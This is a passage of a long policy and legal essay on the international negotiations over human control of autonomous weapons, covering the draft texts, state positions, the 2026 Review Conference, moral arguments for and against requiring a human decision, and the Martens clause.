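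The group may have removed this measure on the last night of talks. Hours before the adoption, Turkey was still recording how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters. A few days later, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters among the missing elements, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The group may have deleted the paragraph or weakened it so much that France thought it no longer contained such a limit.

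Under the December draft, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The commander would have to find out which option her munition has. If it has a radio link, she needs someone monitoring the flight who has the authority to end it. If it has only a timer, she must be prepared to accept whatever happens until the timer runs out.

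Because of the "and/or", a state can comply without giving anyone the ability to call off an attack. This allows for weapons used where an enemy jams communications, but a timer cannot call off an attack if a school bus enters the target area. What counts as "timely" depends on the weapon. A person may have several minutes to stop a loitering munition, and perhaps two seconds to stop a ship's gun.

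The December draft also sets out duties that apply throughout a weapon's life. States should test weapons in realistic simulations, provide understandable interfaces, train operators and reduce automation bias as far as possible. These duties address much of what went wrong with the Patriot.

The December draft asked states to ensure that certain people *understood* a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The chair softened this requirement in September, telling delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure. The revised text provided that these things *can be understood*, which a state could satisfy with a clear manual even if nobody had read it.

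### Whether the list answers the vagueness objection

The December draft matches none of the views held by Crootof's three imaginary states. State X thinks a person must approve every action, but the draft does not require this, and even the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots accept that control need not mean constant direct control over the weapon. State Y considers a veto sufficient, but under the draft the people responsible must also anticipate and limit the weapon's effects. State Z thinks a programmer can provide all the necessary control years earlier, but the draft requires that a human assess the legal obligations and that those who use the weapon be able to control its effects.

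The draft therefore resolves much of the ambiguity. People exercise control mainly by restricting an operation in advance, and they must control its effects. The September wording made this less certain by separating "human" from "control". State Z might now argue that software provides the control while people provide the judgement. The chair's second sentence, under which human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, is the best answer to that argument, provided the sentence survived in full.

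The list is also far more useful to an army than the bare phrase, because staff officers can turn duration, area and target types into settings and orders. But it sets no thresholds, as the ICRC, which supports it, acknowledges. The commander learns from the list that she must limit how long the munition flies, but not whether nine hours is too long.

A small drone that searches the edge of a town for people carrying rifles is a harder case. Its users could restrict it to half an hour, a few streets, one type of target and one attack, and make it destroy itself afterwards. They could also lock every parameter and have a lawyer assess the mission. Even then, they might have no idea whether the first person it found would be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer with a shotgun. The general requirement to anticipate the drone's effects adequately would count against them, but "adequately" is as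 open to interpretation as "meaningful".

The December list is tolerably vague by the standards of humanitarian law, where "excessive" and "feasible" are no more precise. It also identifies facts that a reviewer or court could examine, so the vagueness objection is much weaker against the list than against the phrase alone. The objection becomes somewhat stronger if the final report omits the limit on self-modification or the reference to the number of engagements, because each omission leaves a practical question covered only by the general wording.

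States also disagreed about whether they must follow the list at all. The proposal of 1 September introduced the measures with "include, inter alia". Turkey read them as examples, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that such wording would make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC considered every measure necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It pointed out that some measures already required only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon, whether or not they do so in a given case.

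### What legal force the words have

Turkey's recorded view is that the references to control create no new legal standard. It based this on an argument it had made earlier in the final week of talks, that a customary rule needs consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law requires it. Turkey did not think human control met this test. It understood every "must" in the report as applying only as far as a state was already bound. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

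The ICRC does not regard control as a new standard either. It reads existing law as requiring people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself. The ICRC and Turkey can therefore accept the same sentence while disagreeing about what the law already contains.

The United States calls control and human judgement "components" of compliance with humanitarian law and says they should not be legal rules themselves. It accepts that people must make certain judgements in good faith, on the information available at the time, and put them into effect through measures of control. Suppose the commander launches the Harpy NG for nine hours without restricting the area, and it happens to hit only enemy radars. On the ICRC's view, she may have broken the law by using a weapon whose effects she could not limit. The United States does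 not consider failing to take a listed measure a breach in itself, so a lawyer applying its view would ask whether she had violated distinction, proportionality or precautions.

Russia's position shows that states can agree on the word "control" without agreeing to common rules. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law. He added that each state should choose the forms and methods of control, and that he saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions.

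Human Rights Watch welcomed the final report for affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. It also considered the report weaker than the group's discussions warranted, and named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened it. The public record supports this criticism in part. The December draft linked control to "international law, in particular" humanitarian law. The United States proposed referring instead to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict, because it worried that the broader phrase would suggest that control had a legal basis outside those rules. Bangladesh and Panama preferred the broader phrase, partly because it would include human rights law. The revised draft used language from the convention's preamble, which the United States had cited, and the chair used the narrower wording when he presented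 the final report.

Some of the other losses are harder to attribute. Under one paragraph of the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair deleted it on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The group then discussed the paragraphs on control in an informal session, off the public record. Afterwards, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

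The ICRC regarded the July draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it urged states to keep the detail in the measures on control. But it also asked them to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

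### The Review Conference of November 2026

The final report asked the convention's Review Conference to endorse its contents and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. States differed widely on the next stage. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. The United States asked for several years, more annual sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. India favoured continued deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Panama, doubtful about more talks without a negotiating mandate, proposed limiting any such meetings to five days.

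Supporters of a treaty had a much larger majority at the General Assembly in New York, which can adopt resolutions by vote. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views that he published the following year. It passed a second in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another. Anews reported that the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions put pressure on opponents but do not bind them, and they cannot override the consensus rule in Geneva.

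The Assembly could also provide a route to a treaty outside the CCW, though the states that want a treaty disagree about whether to use that route. South Africa supported a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the convention brings together states with different military capabilities and security interests. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

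Four days before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th, but delegates negotiated through the night into the 21st.

States did not agree to negotiate a treaty. More than 100 wanted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that relays The Guardian's account. It says that Russia obstructed tighter limits by dragging out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy drone use on both sides, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Yeni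 Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, also names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement.

The conference's president said the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument as a compromise, because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

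The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The campaign's executive director said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Part of the group's agenda is already clear. In September, France and the United States both asked for further work on the legal review of modified weapons. France also wanted to resume discussion of limits on the changes a weapon can make to its own mission.

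## Moral arguments for requiring a human decision

The Geneva drafts justify human control mainly as a means of complying with humanitarian law. If machines came to comply with that law better than soldiers do, anyone who still wanted a person to decide would need a moral reason.

A thought experiment can help show whether there is a moral reason to require a human decision. Suppose an army has an autonomous weapon that attacks both people and vehicles. The army's best human unit makes ten wrongful strikes in every 1,000, while the machine makes five in every 1,000 on the same missions and with the same military results. A wrongful strike here is one that hits someone or something the law protects, or does excessive harm to civilians, whether or not anyone is to blame. No army has publicly shown that it has such a machine.

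The ICRC distinguishes objections based on the limits of technology from ethical objections that do not depend on what technology can do, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). The thought experiment assumes that the technological objections have been met, which is a large assumption. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey finds the technological objections the most convincing. A person can recognise insurgents burying their dead, or children forced to carry rifles. Sharkey sees no good reason to expect that engineers can program or train a machine to understand such situations.

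If she is right, the better machine will never exist for most fighting on land, and the legal case for human control is enough. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, see a risk in relying on the legal case. If campaigners oppose the weapons because the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, that objection no longer applies once the weapons can. Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners to put the argument from human dignity first.

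### Dignity

Christof Heyns, the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, made one of the best-known dignity arguments. In *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life*, Heyns (2017) called killing by such a weapon "death by algorithm". The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Every person has a worth that anyone who decides to kill her must be able to recognise.
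2. A machine cannot recognise it.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, nobody who could recognise her worth has decided on her death.
4. The attack therefore wrongs her, even if it is lawful and even if a human attacker would have killed more people.

Heyns wrote that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to "an object that has to be destroyed", and that the target cannot even try to appeal to an enemy's humanity. He thought such weapons also harm the dignity of the people in whose name the army fights, because those people lose the opportunity to make a moral decision.

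A machine that made fewer wrongful strikes would not refute this argument, which does not depend on their number. The argument's weak point is its third step, because a bomb cannot recognise anyone's worth either. The usual reply is that a person aims the bomb, so the bomb decides nothing. But if a machine cannot grasp what a life is worth, it is doubtful that it decides anything in the moral sense. The people who built and launched it do decide, and they can value a life as well as a bomber's crew can. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), two international lawyers who oppose autonomous weapons, raise the same difficulty in *Programmed to Obey*. If programmers enable a weapon to attack a lawful target, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from a soldier's.

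A supporter of the dignity argument can answer that the programmers and the commander chose only a kind of target, and that nobody considered this particular person. This distinguishes the machine from a sniper, but much less from an artillery crew that fires at a map reference without knowing who is in the trench. If being killed this way wrongs the machine's victims, it also wronged a large share of the soldiers who died in the First World War. The objection applies even more clearly to landmines, yet the successful campaign against them emphasized their failure to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

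Sharkey identifies three possible answers to whether autonomous weapons offend dignity in a way that other weapons do not. The first is that all killing in war offends dignity, the second is that any weapon does if it causes extreme suffering or humiliation, and the third is that only autonomous weapons do, because machines cannot value life. She concludes that autonomous weapons do compromise dignity but are not unique in this, and that people disagree too much about what dignity means for a ban to rest on it alone.

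The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticism Sharkey reviews, ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right not to be treated merely as a means. He denies that a machine humiliates people simply by selecting them as targets. He is more concerned about civilians who live in dread of an unpredictable weapon that only one side possesses. That dread could be severe enough to violate their dignity, but missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause it too. He is less concerned about soldiers, because they know what war involves and may have been able to opt out, though this argument is weaker for conscripts.

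The victim may also not care whether a person or a machine selects her. A villager who could choose which of the two forces operated near her home would probably choose the machine, because it halves her risk of a wrongful strike. Her preference does not settle whether she is wronged, since people can be wronged without minding or knowing, as when someone secretly reads their letters. Still, it is hard to argue that the army insults her by using the weapon she would have chosen. An enemy soldier has less reason to prefer the machine, because he is a lawful target for either force and benefits from the machine only if he surrenders or is wounded.

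Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objects that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gives an argument in *Robots and respect* (2016). He accepts that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a prohibition. In his view, what counts as respect for an enemy depends partly on shared conventions, as does respect for the dead. Widespread revulsion at killing by machine is therefore some evidence that it expresses disrespect. This explains why people might object to a robot and tolerate a howitzer, but it also means that killing by robot could become less wrong as people grew used to it.

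The dignity argument applies even if machines make fewer errors than humans, because it does not depend on error rates. By itself, however, it seems too weak to justify requiring a human decision if that would lead to five additional wrongful strikes in every thousand, most of whose victims would have had no say in the matter.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, made a related argument in 2012 that depends less on the victim's worth than on the nature of law. He held that soldiers cannot apply the law of war like the rules of chess. Under ICRC guidance, for example, a civilian is a lawful target only if her actions cross a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly and are designed to support one side against another. Someone has to interpret each condition. Asaro concluded that justice "cannot be delegated to automated processes".

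A court that convicted people on the output of an accurate machine, without hearing them, would deny them something they were owed, but a soldier in combat gives nobody a hearing and may have only seconds to interpret anything. If careful lawyers would approve a larger share of the machine's strikes than of soldiers' strikes, the machine's inability to interpret the law has not made the law's application worse. People would still have to interpret the law to decide which strikes were wrongful and whether the machine should be in service at all. Asaro's argument is therefore good support for human judgement over the machine's criteria and results, but much weaker support for human judgement in each attack.

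### Responsibility

Sparrow made an earlier argument, about blame, in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. To fight a war justly, an army must ensure that there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for each death.
2. It is unfair to blame designers or commanders for a strike that they neither chose nor could predict.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine, which cannot suffer punishment.
4. If a weapon is autonomous enough, there is nobody to hold responsible for the deaths it causes, so using it is unjust.

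He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own and so are not fully under their commander's control, but are too young to be fully responsible for what they do.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, describe how the responsibility gap might arise in a criminal court. The commander, the programmers, the manufacturer and the weapon's reviewers could each point to their own limited role and to the system's complexity.

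The obvious objection is that a human did make a decision, because the commander chose to launch the weapon. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, develops this idea in a chapter on "advance control directives", which are modelled on the advance care directives that patients use to state which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. Before an operation, commanders would study the weapon in simulations, slowed down for systems that act too fast to follow and sped up for those that do nothing for days. They would then set out what the system may do and accept responsibility for it. A signature alone would not be enough, because Devitt holds that a person is morally responsible only if she decides freely, has the necessary knowledge, and could reasonably foresee the consequences.

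The commander of the better machine can meet these conditions fairly well. If she authorises 200 strikes, she should expect about one to be wrongful. She cannot know which one, but she accepts a known risk, like an officer who orders a barrage knowing that some shells will fall short. Sparrow's second premise is therefore false for foreseeable kinds of mistakes. It remains plausible for a machine that fails in ways its tests never revealed, a weakness that could not be detected by counting its past errors.

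A commander can accept a risk without being to blame for a resulting death, so if the commander was careful, the family of the person killed may find no culprit. Human decisions can also lead to deaths for which nobody is found to be at fault. American investigators, for example, found no negligence by the Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003. Suppose that six of the human unit's ten wrongful strikes were somebody's fault, and that none of the machine's five were. Taken literally, Sparrow's first premise counts against both forces, because both cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. If the aim is to minimise strikes that are nobody's fault, the premise favours the human unit, which has four to the machine's five, but few of the people at risk would accept five more wrongful strikes for that reason.

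Blaming someone also deters carelessness and gives families an explanation. But a commander who must answer for the launch has reason to be careful, and a state can investigate and pay compensation even if nobody is guilty. The responsibility argument is strong against a weapon whose behaviour its users cannot foresee, but much weaker against a more reliable one.

### Discretion

Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law as well as people or better. They also set aside accountability, and ask whether anything of value would still be lost. Their reasoning depends on the structure of the law of war:

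1. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to.
2. A person who is about to attack can therefore hold back, for a good reason or for none.
3. This possibility is part of the dignity of both people. The attacker remains to some degree the author of her own life, and the target's fate is not sealed.
4. An autonomous weapon removes the possibility if no human can intervene in the decision to attack a particular target.
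5. Using such a weapon therefore has a moral cost even if every strike is lawful, and an army needs strong reasons to justify it.

An episode from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War illustrates the argument. An enemy soldier, presumably carrying a message to an officer, jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him. He admitted he was a poor shot, but said he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot Fascists, and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". The philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected five such stories, thought they were central to understanding why war has rules.

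The better machine would identify an enemy soldier who had not surrendered, and would fire. This strike is lawful, so it would not be among the machine's five wrongful ones. The comparison with the human unit covers only unlawful harm, so it omits the people soldiers spare when they could lawfully attack them. Suppose that for every 1,000 strikes, the human unit also spares 20 lawful targets and the machine spares none. The machine then prevents five wrongful strikes but attacks 20 people whom soldiers would have spared.

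Nobody knows how many soldiers hold their fire out of mercy. The American officer S. L. A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that most riflemen did not fire at the enemy, but historians doubt that he had the evidence, and a soldier who does not fire may be frightened rather than merciful.

Mercy can also endanger others. The message that Orwell's runner was carrying might have brought an attack on Orwell's own comrades. The freedom that lets soldiers hold back also lets them kill out of anger or hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise this problem with arguments from compassion, so they rest their case on choice itself. But the value of choice is harder to see if people use it unfairly. Orwell spared the runner because he was visibly "a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". Soldiers may see that similarity more readily in some enemies than in others, so mercy could depend on a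 man's race or language.

It is also debatable whose choice the law protects. Under most countries' military law, a soldier who receives a lawful order to attack may not simply refuse, so much of the freedom to hold back belongs to commanders and governments. They can use it before launching a machine, for instance by excluding retreating soldiers from its targets. Shany and Shereshevsky include the chain of command in their account. Their best reply is that some reasons for mercy appear only at the moment of attack, when a commander at headquarters cannot see them. But a gun crew ten miles away cannot see them either, so the argument is strongest where a machine would replace someone who can see the target and has little force where it replaces an artillery shell.

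Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their case would be weaker if engineers built restraint into the machine, though they see few signs that any state plans to do so. If the machine spared one lawful target in 50 at random, about as many people would survive as under the human unit, and each target could hope to be among them. Most people would probably feel that such a lottery lacks what matters about mercy. If so, mercy matters because one person recognises another, and not only because it offers hope or leaves the outcome open. This brings back the dignity argument. Alternatively, the machine could spare anyone who poses no immediate threat. That might save more lives than soldiers' mercy does, and would spare people on more equal terms. Shany and Shereshevsky note that this restraint would itself be scripted, but a person spared by it would probably not object.

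Their argument for exempting software that only recommends targets is less convincing. They say that a person remains formally free to reject the recommendation, even under heavy pressure, and that courts hold soldiers criminally responsible under severe pressure too. But pressure is different from ignorance. If the Israeli officers who described the Lavender system are right, a reviewer with 20 seconds learned little about a target except that he was male. Such a reviewer can refuse, but he sees nothing that might make him want to, and a choice is worth protecting only if the person making it can see some of what Orwell saw.

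Despite these problems, the discretion argument, unlike the other moral arguments, identifies people who would die because a machine made the decision, and whose deaths would never show up in a record of legal compliance. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine might be justified if it dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering, and they would require states to prove this in a weapons review. They do not say whether halving the number of wrongful strikes would be enough. The answer should depend partly on how many people soldiers actually spare.

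### The case for the safer machine

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the leading argument against requiring a human decision in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until its target is clearer, even if the enemy destroys it as a result. It also lacks fear, anger, and the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack that broke the law of war or the rules of engagement.

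He had evidence that soldiers often fall short. In an American army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half thought that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. The point about self-preservation also fits the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, because they believed a missile was about to hit them, while an unmanned battery could have waited.

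In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argued that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who "perceives the world accurately, understands rationally, is impervious to negative emotions". According to psychological research, biases, emotions and physical limits distort real soldiers' decisions, most of all in danger. An army cannot train soldiers out of this, because it cannot safely expose recruits to a realistic fear of death.

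Heller (2025) set out the test he prefers in a later reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Under this test, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the weapon can comply with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers can, and the state that wants to use it must prove this. He thinks machines may pass fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He argues that most of the law's distinctions depend on visible facts, such as a uniform or raised hands, which a machine could learn to recognise. He accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

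The moral case against requiring a human decision is then quite simple:

1. Other things being equal, an army should fight in the way that causes the fewest wrongful strikes.
2. The machine makes half as many as the best human unit.
3. An army that sends the human unit when the machine is available therefore exposes people to harm that it could have avoided.
4. Doing so is wrong unless something else of enough weight justifies it.

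Heller considers it "ethically problematic" to reject autonomous weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties. He points out that a civilian killed by a soldier's mistake gains nothing from a human having made it. He adds that Sparrow would change his mind if machines proved better at obeying the law. If so, Sparrow's opposition is less absolute than that of other critics.

Heller's critics doubt that anyone could establish the second premise. Marta Bo, another international lawyer, points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that a machine's accuracy in tests may not predict its accuracy in a new war. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an imagined, perfectly rational machine, much the same fault he finds in others. These are good reasons for scepticism about any actual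 weapon. Heller replies that the comparison remains an empirical question, and that soldiers are also hard to test in realistic conditions.

Even if the machine halves the rate of wrongful strikes, as the thought experiment assumes, his conclusion does not follow in every case, because the number of wrongful strikes could still rise. If the machine is cheap and never tires, the army might carry out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000, and 15 would be wrongful instead of ten. Shany and Shereshevsky fear a battlefield on which machines attack every lawful target all the time. In work that Sharkey reviews, Tamburrini adds that governments may start wars more readily if their own soldiers are not at risk.

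An average can also hide who bears the risk. The machine's five mistakes might all fall on farmers who carry shotguns, while the human unit's ten are spread across the whole population. The total would be lower, but farmers might be in more danger from the machine than from the human unit, and could reasonably object.

The argument also assumes that the army must choose between the machine and people. The army could instead let the machine select targets and require a person to approve each strike. If she can cancel strikes but not add any, and nobody designs or uses the machine less carefully because she is there, the number of wrongful strikes cannot rise above five. It may well fall, because machines sometimes make mistakes that a person would easily notice. If automation bias leads her to approve almost everything, she will prevent few wrongful strikes but still cause none. She might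 also spare some lawful targets out of sympathy, such as a soldier holding up his trousers.

Requiring a human operator's approval has drawbacks. The operator may reject lawful strikes for no good reason, a tendency Heller calls "undertrust", and the enemies who survive may kill the operator's comrades or prolong the battle. The operator also needs time, information and a working radio link. An army may reasonably forgo approval when a missile is seconds from a ship. But if a machine makes better targeting decisions than people, that shows only that replacing it with people would lead to more deaths. It is not an objection to having a person who can stop the machine.

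### What each argument would require

The responsibility argument supports human control over the decision to deploy. A named commander must know how the weapon fails, set its limits and answer for the result. She can do this without approving every strike. Asaro's argument about interpretation supports a similar arrangement, in which people decide what the machine may attack and check afterwards what it did. Concern about the number of strikes and wars also applies to the decision to deploy, and to the government that orders the weapons.

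The arguments from dignity and discretion support human control over attacks on people. They give no reason for a person to approve each shot of a ship's gun against incoming missiles, which have no dignity to violate or lives to spare. The radar-seeking munition is harder to classify. It attacks an object, but a radar often has a crew, and one of them may be someone a soldier would choose to spare. Anyone who would require human decisions only when people are the target must explain why it matters less when a machine kills people inside a vehicle. One could answer that the munition treats the radar as the threat and the crew's deaths are a consequence, but that difference probably wouldn't matter much to the crew.

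None of these moral arguments requires a human decision on every strike against every kind of target. The practical argument that a person can catch a machine's mistakes comes closest. It applies to buildings and vehicles as well as people wherever there is time for a check, but it would weaken if experience showed that the checks no longer caught mistakes.

For a drone that hunts people in a town, the moral arguments mostly support the same conclusion. The arguments from dignity and discretion favour having a person approve each attack, and the argument for using the safer machine is no objection to this as long as the person can only block attacks. The arguments conflict if the enemy jams the link between the drone and that person. The army could then let the drone continue alone, or send soldiers who would make twice as many wrongful strikes. Since the law never obliges the army to attack,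 it could also wait and accept the setback to its mission.

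## How moral reasons enter the law of weapons

States can bind themselves by treaty to ban a weapon for any reason, including the belief that a machine should never choose which person to kill. Until they agree to such a ban, anyone who claims that the law already requires a human decision has to show where that requirement comes from.

### Whether the law needs a moral premise

Many governments derive the need for control from humanitarian law alone:

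1. Humanitarian law places the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions on people.
2. People can fulfil these duties only if they can anticipate and limit what a weapon will do.
3. They therefore need some control over it.

A government that finds talk of human dignity confused can still accept every step of the legal argument. In September 2026, the chair of the expert group presented control and human judgment as a way to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to a United Nations transcript. The legal argument appeals even to Russia, which opposes new restrictions and claimed at the same meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could make war less harmful.

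This argument's weakness is that the amount of human control it requires depends on the weapon. Suppose a drone hunts armed people in a town, and tests show that it recognises surrender and makes fewer mistakes than infantry. A commander who knows the drone and the streets well might be able to anticipate and limit its effects before launch. The argument still requires her to do this, but gives no reason for a person to approve each target. Anyone who wants that approval no matter how reliable the drone becomes needs another premise, for example that only a person should decide to kill someone.

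The ICRC's reading of the law partly avoids this problem. If the three duties presuppose human judgement, a person must judge no matter how good the machine is. But this doesn't establish what she must judge, since approving a well-tested weapon for use on a given street on a given afternoon is also a judgement about a particular context.

Existing law also depends on moral judgment. Applying the word "excessive" requires some view of how much harm is too much. States have already agreed to such terms, so an officer need not reopen the moral debate behind them. The legal position is best understood as a claim that states need no *new* moral premise. This is plausible for weapons whose effects are hard to predict, but not for the very accurate drone. Most weapons that would search for targets among civilians today probably have effects that are hard to predict.

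In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC called for rules beyond existing humanitarian law to address "humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns", including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Most of its reasons for the ban are practical. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It is also concerned that police might use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might acquire them. A government could accept these reasons without taking any view about dignity. But they are predictions, and better technology could weaken at least the one about unlawful attacks in combat.

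Some delegations object to the concept of human control because it does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes Pakistan's reply that states should ask whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words have appeared before. That is a good answer if states are writing new law, since there is little point in a treaty that adds nothing, but it does not show that states already have a duty to maintain human control.

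### The Martens clause

One provision of existing law, the Martens clause, refers to morality directly. It originated at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where delegates disagreed about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to be free to punish them, while Belgium and other small states wanted to protect their right to resist. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, proposed a declaration for cases the new rules did not cover. Under it, people would remain protected by international law, as it resulted from the usages of civilised nations, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience.

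The conference put this "Martens clause" in the preamble and left the original dispute unresolved. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese later argued that the clause was mainly a diplomatic manoeuvre and the delegates had not meant to create new sources of law.

States repeated the clause in 1907 and included versions of it in the Geneva Conventions of 1949. In 1977 they placed it in the first article of Additional Protocol I, which refers to established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The preamble to the CCW also contains it, and the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 repeats it almost word for word. Lawyers read it in three ways.

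On one reading, the Martens Clause is a reminder that customary law still applies, so a government cannot argue that it may do whatever no treaty forbids. This matters for countries such as the United States and Turkey, which have not joined Additional Protocol I. On this reading, though, the clause adds nothing to custom, and Turkey stated for the record that accepting the expert group's wording did not mean recognising it as settled custom, according to a United Nations transcript.

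In January 2000 the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal gave its trial judgment in Kupreškić, a case about the massacre of Muslims in the Bosnian village of Ahmići. It held that courts should refer to the Martens clause's principles of humanity and public conscience when a rule is not precise enough, though these principles are not independent sources of law. This could affect the commander of the drone, who must take all feasible precautions. If someone could check each target over a radio link, and waiting would do little harm, a court would have a reason to count the check as a precaution she should have taken. If the enemy jams the link, the check is not feasible, and the clause cannot change that.

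If the principles of humanity and public conscience are an independent source of legal obligation, a weapon could be illegal because it offends them, even if no treaty or custom forbids it. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen defended a version of this view in 1996, when he dissented from the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons.

The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The court said that the Martens clause undoubtedly still applied and had been an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. It treated the clause as confirming that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons.

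Campaigners had sent the court millions of signed declarations of public conscience, but it did not find that nuclear weapons were completely banned. It held that using them would generally be unlawful, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this holding, and it passed on the president's casting vote. If the clause could outlaw a weapon by itself, nuclear weapons would have been an obvious case. The opinion fits the first reading best but does not rule out the second.

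### Human Rights Watch's argument

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic applied the clause to autonomous weapons in *Heed the Call* (2018):

1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the clause applies to them.
2. The principles of humanity require humane treatment and respect for life and dignity. A machine cannot provide these, because it has no compassion and cannot make legal and ethical judgements.
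3. Public opinion and the statements of experts, religious leaders and many governments show that the weapons also offend the public conscience.
4. States should therefore ban them.

Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, had already rejected the first step in 2013. He described the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and argued that so many treaties now govern warfare that few gaps are left. Human Rights Watch does not think general rules fill the gap. Either view can be taken too far, since the clause would apply to almost every new weapon if it covered any weapon that no treaty names, and would never apply if general rules were always enough to fill the gap.

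Others reply that the clause cannot create a ban by itself. They are probably right, given the 1996 opinion and the Kupreškić judgment. But Human Rights Watch does not need the clause to create a ban, because it concludes that states should write a treaty.

Earlier campaigns used the clause in much the same way. As Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) points out, the preamble to the Mine Ban Treaty refers to the public conscience, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons describes any use of them as abhorrent to that conscience. In both treaties, however, the ban is in the operative articles, which bind only states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

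### Evidence of a public conscience

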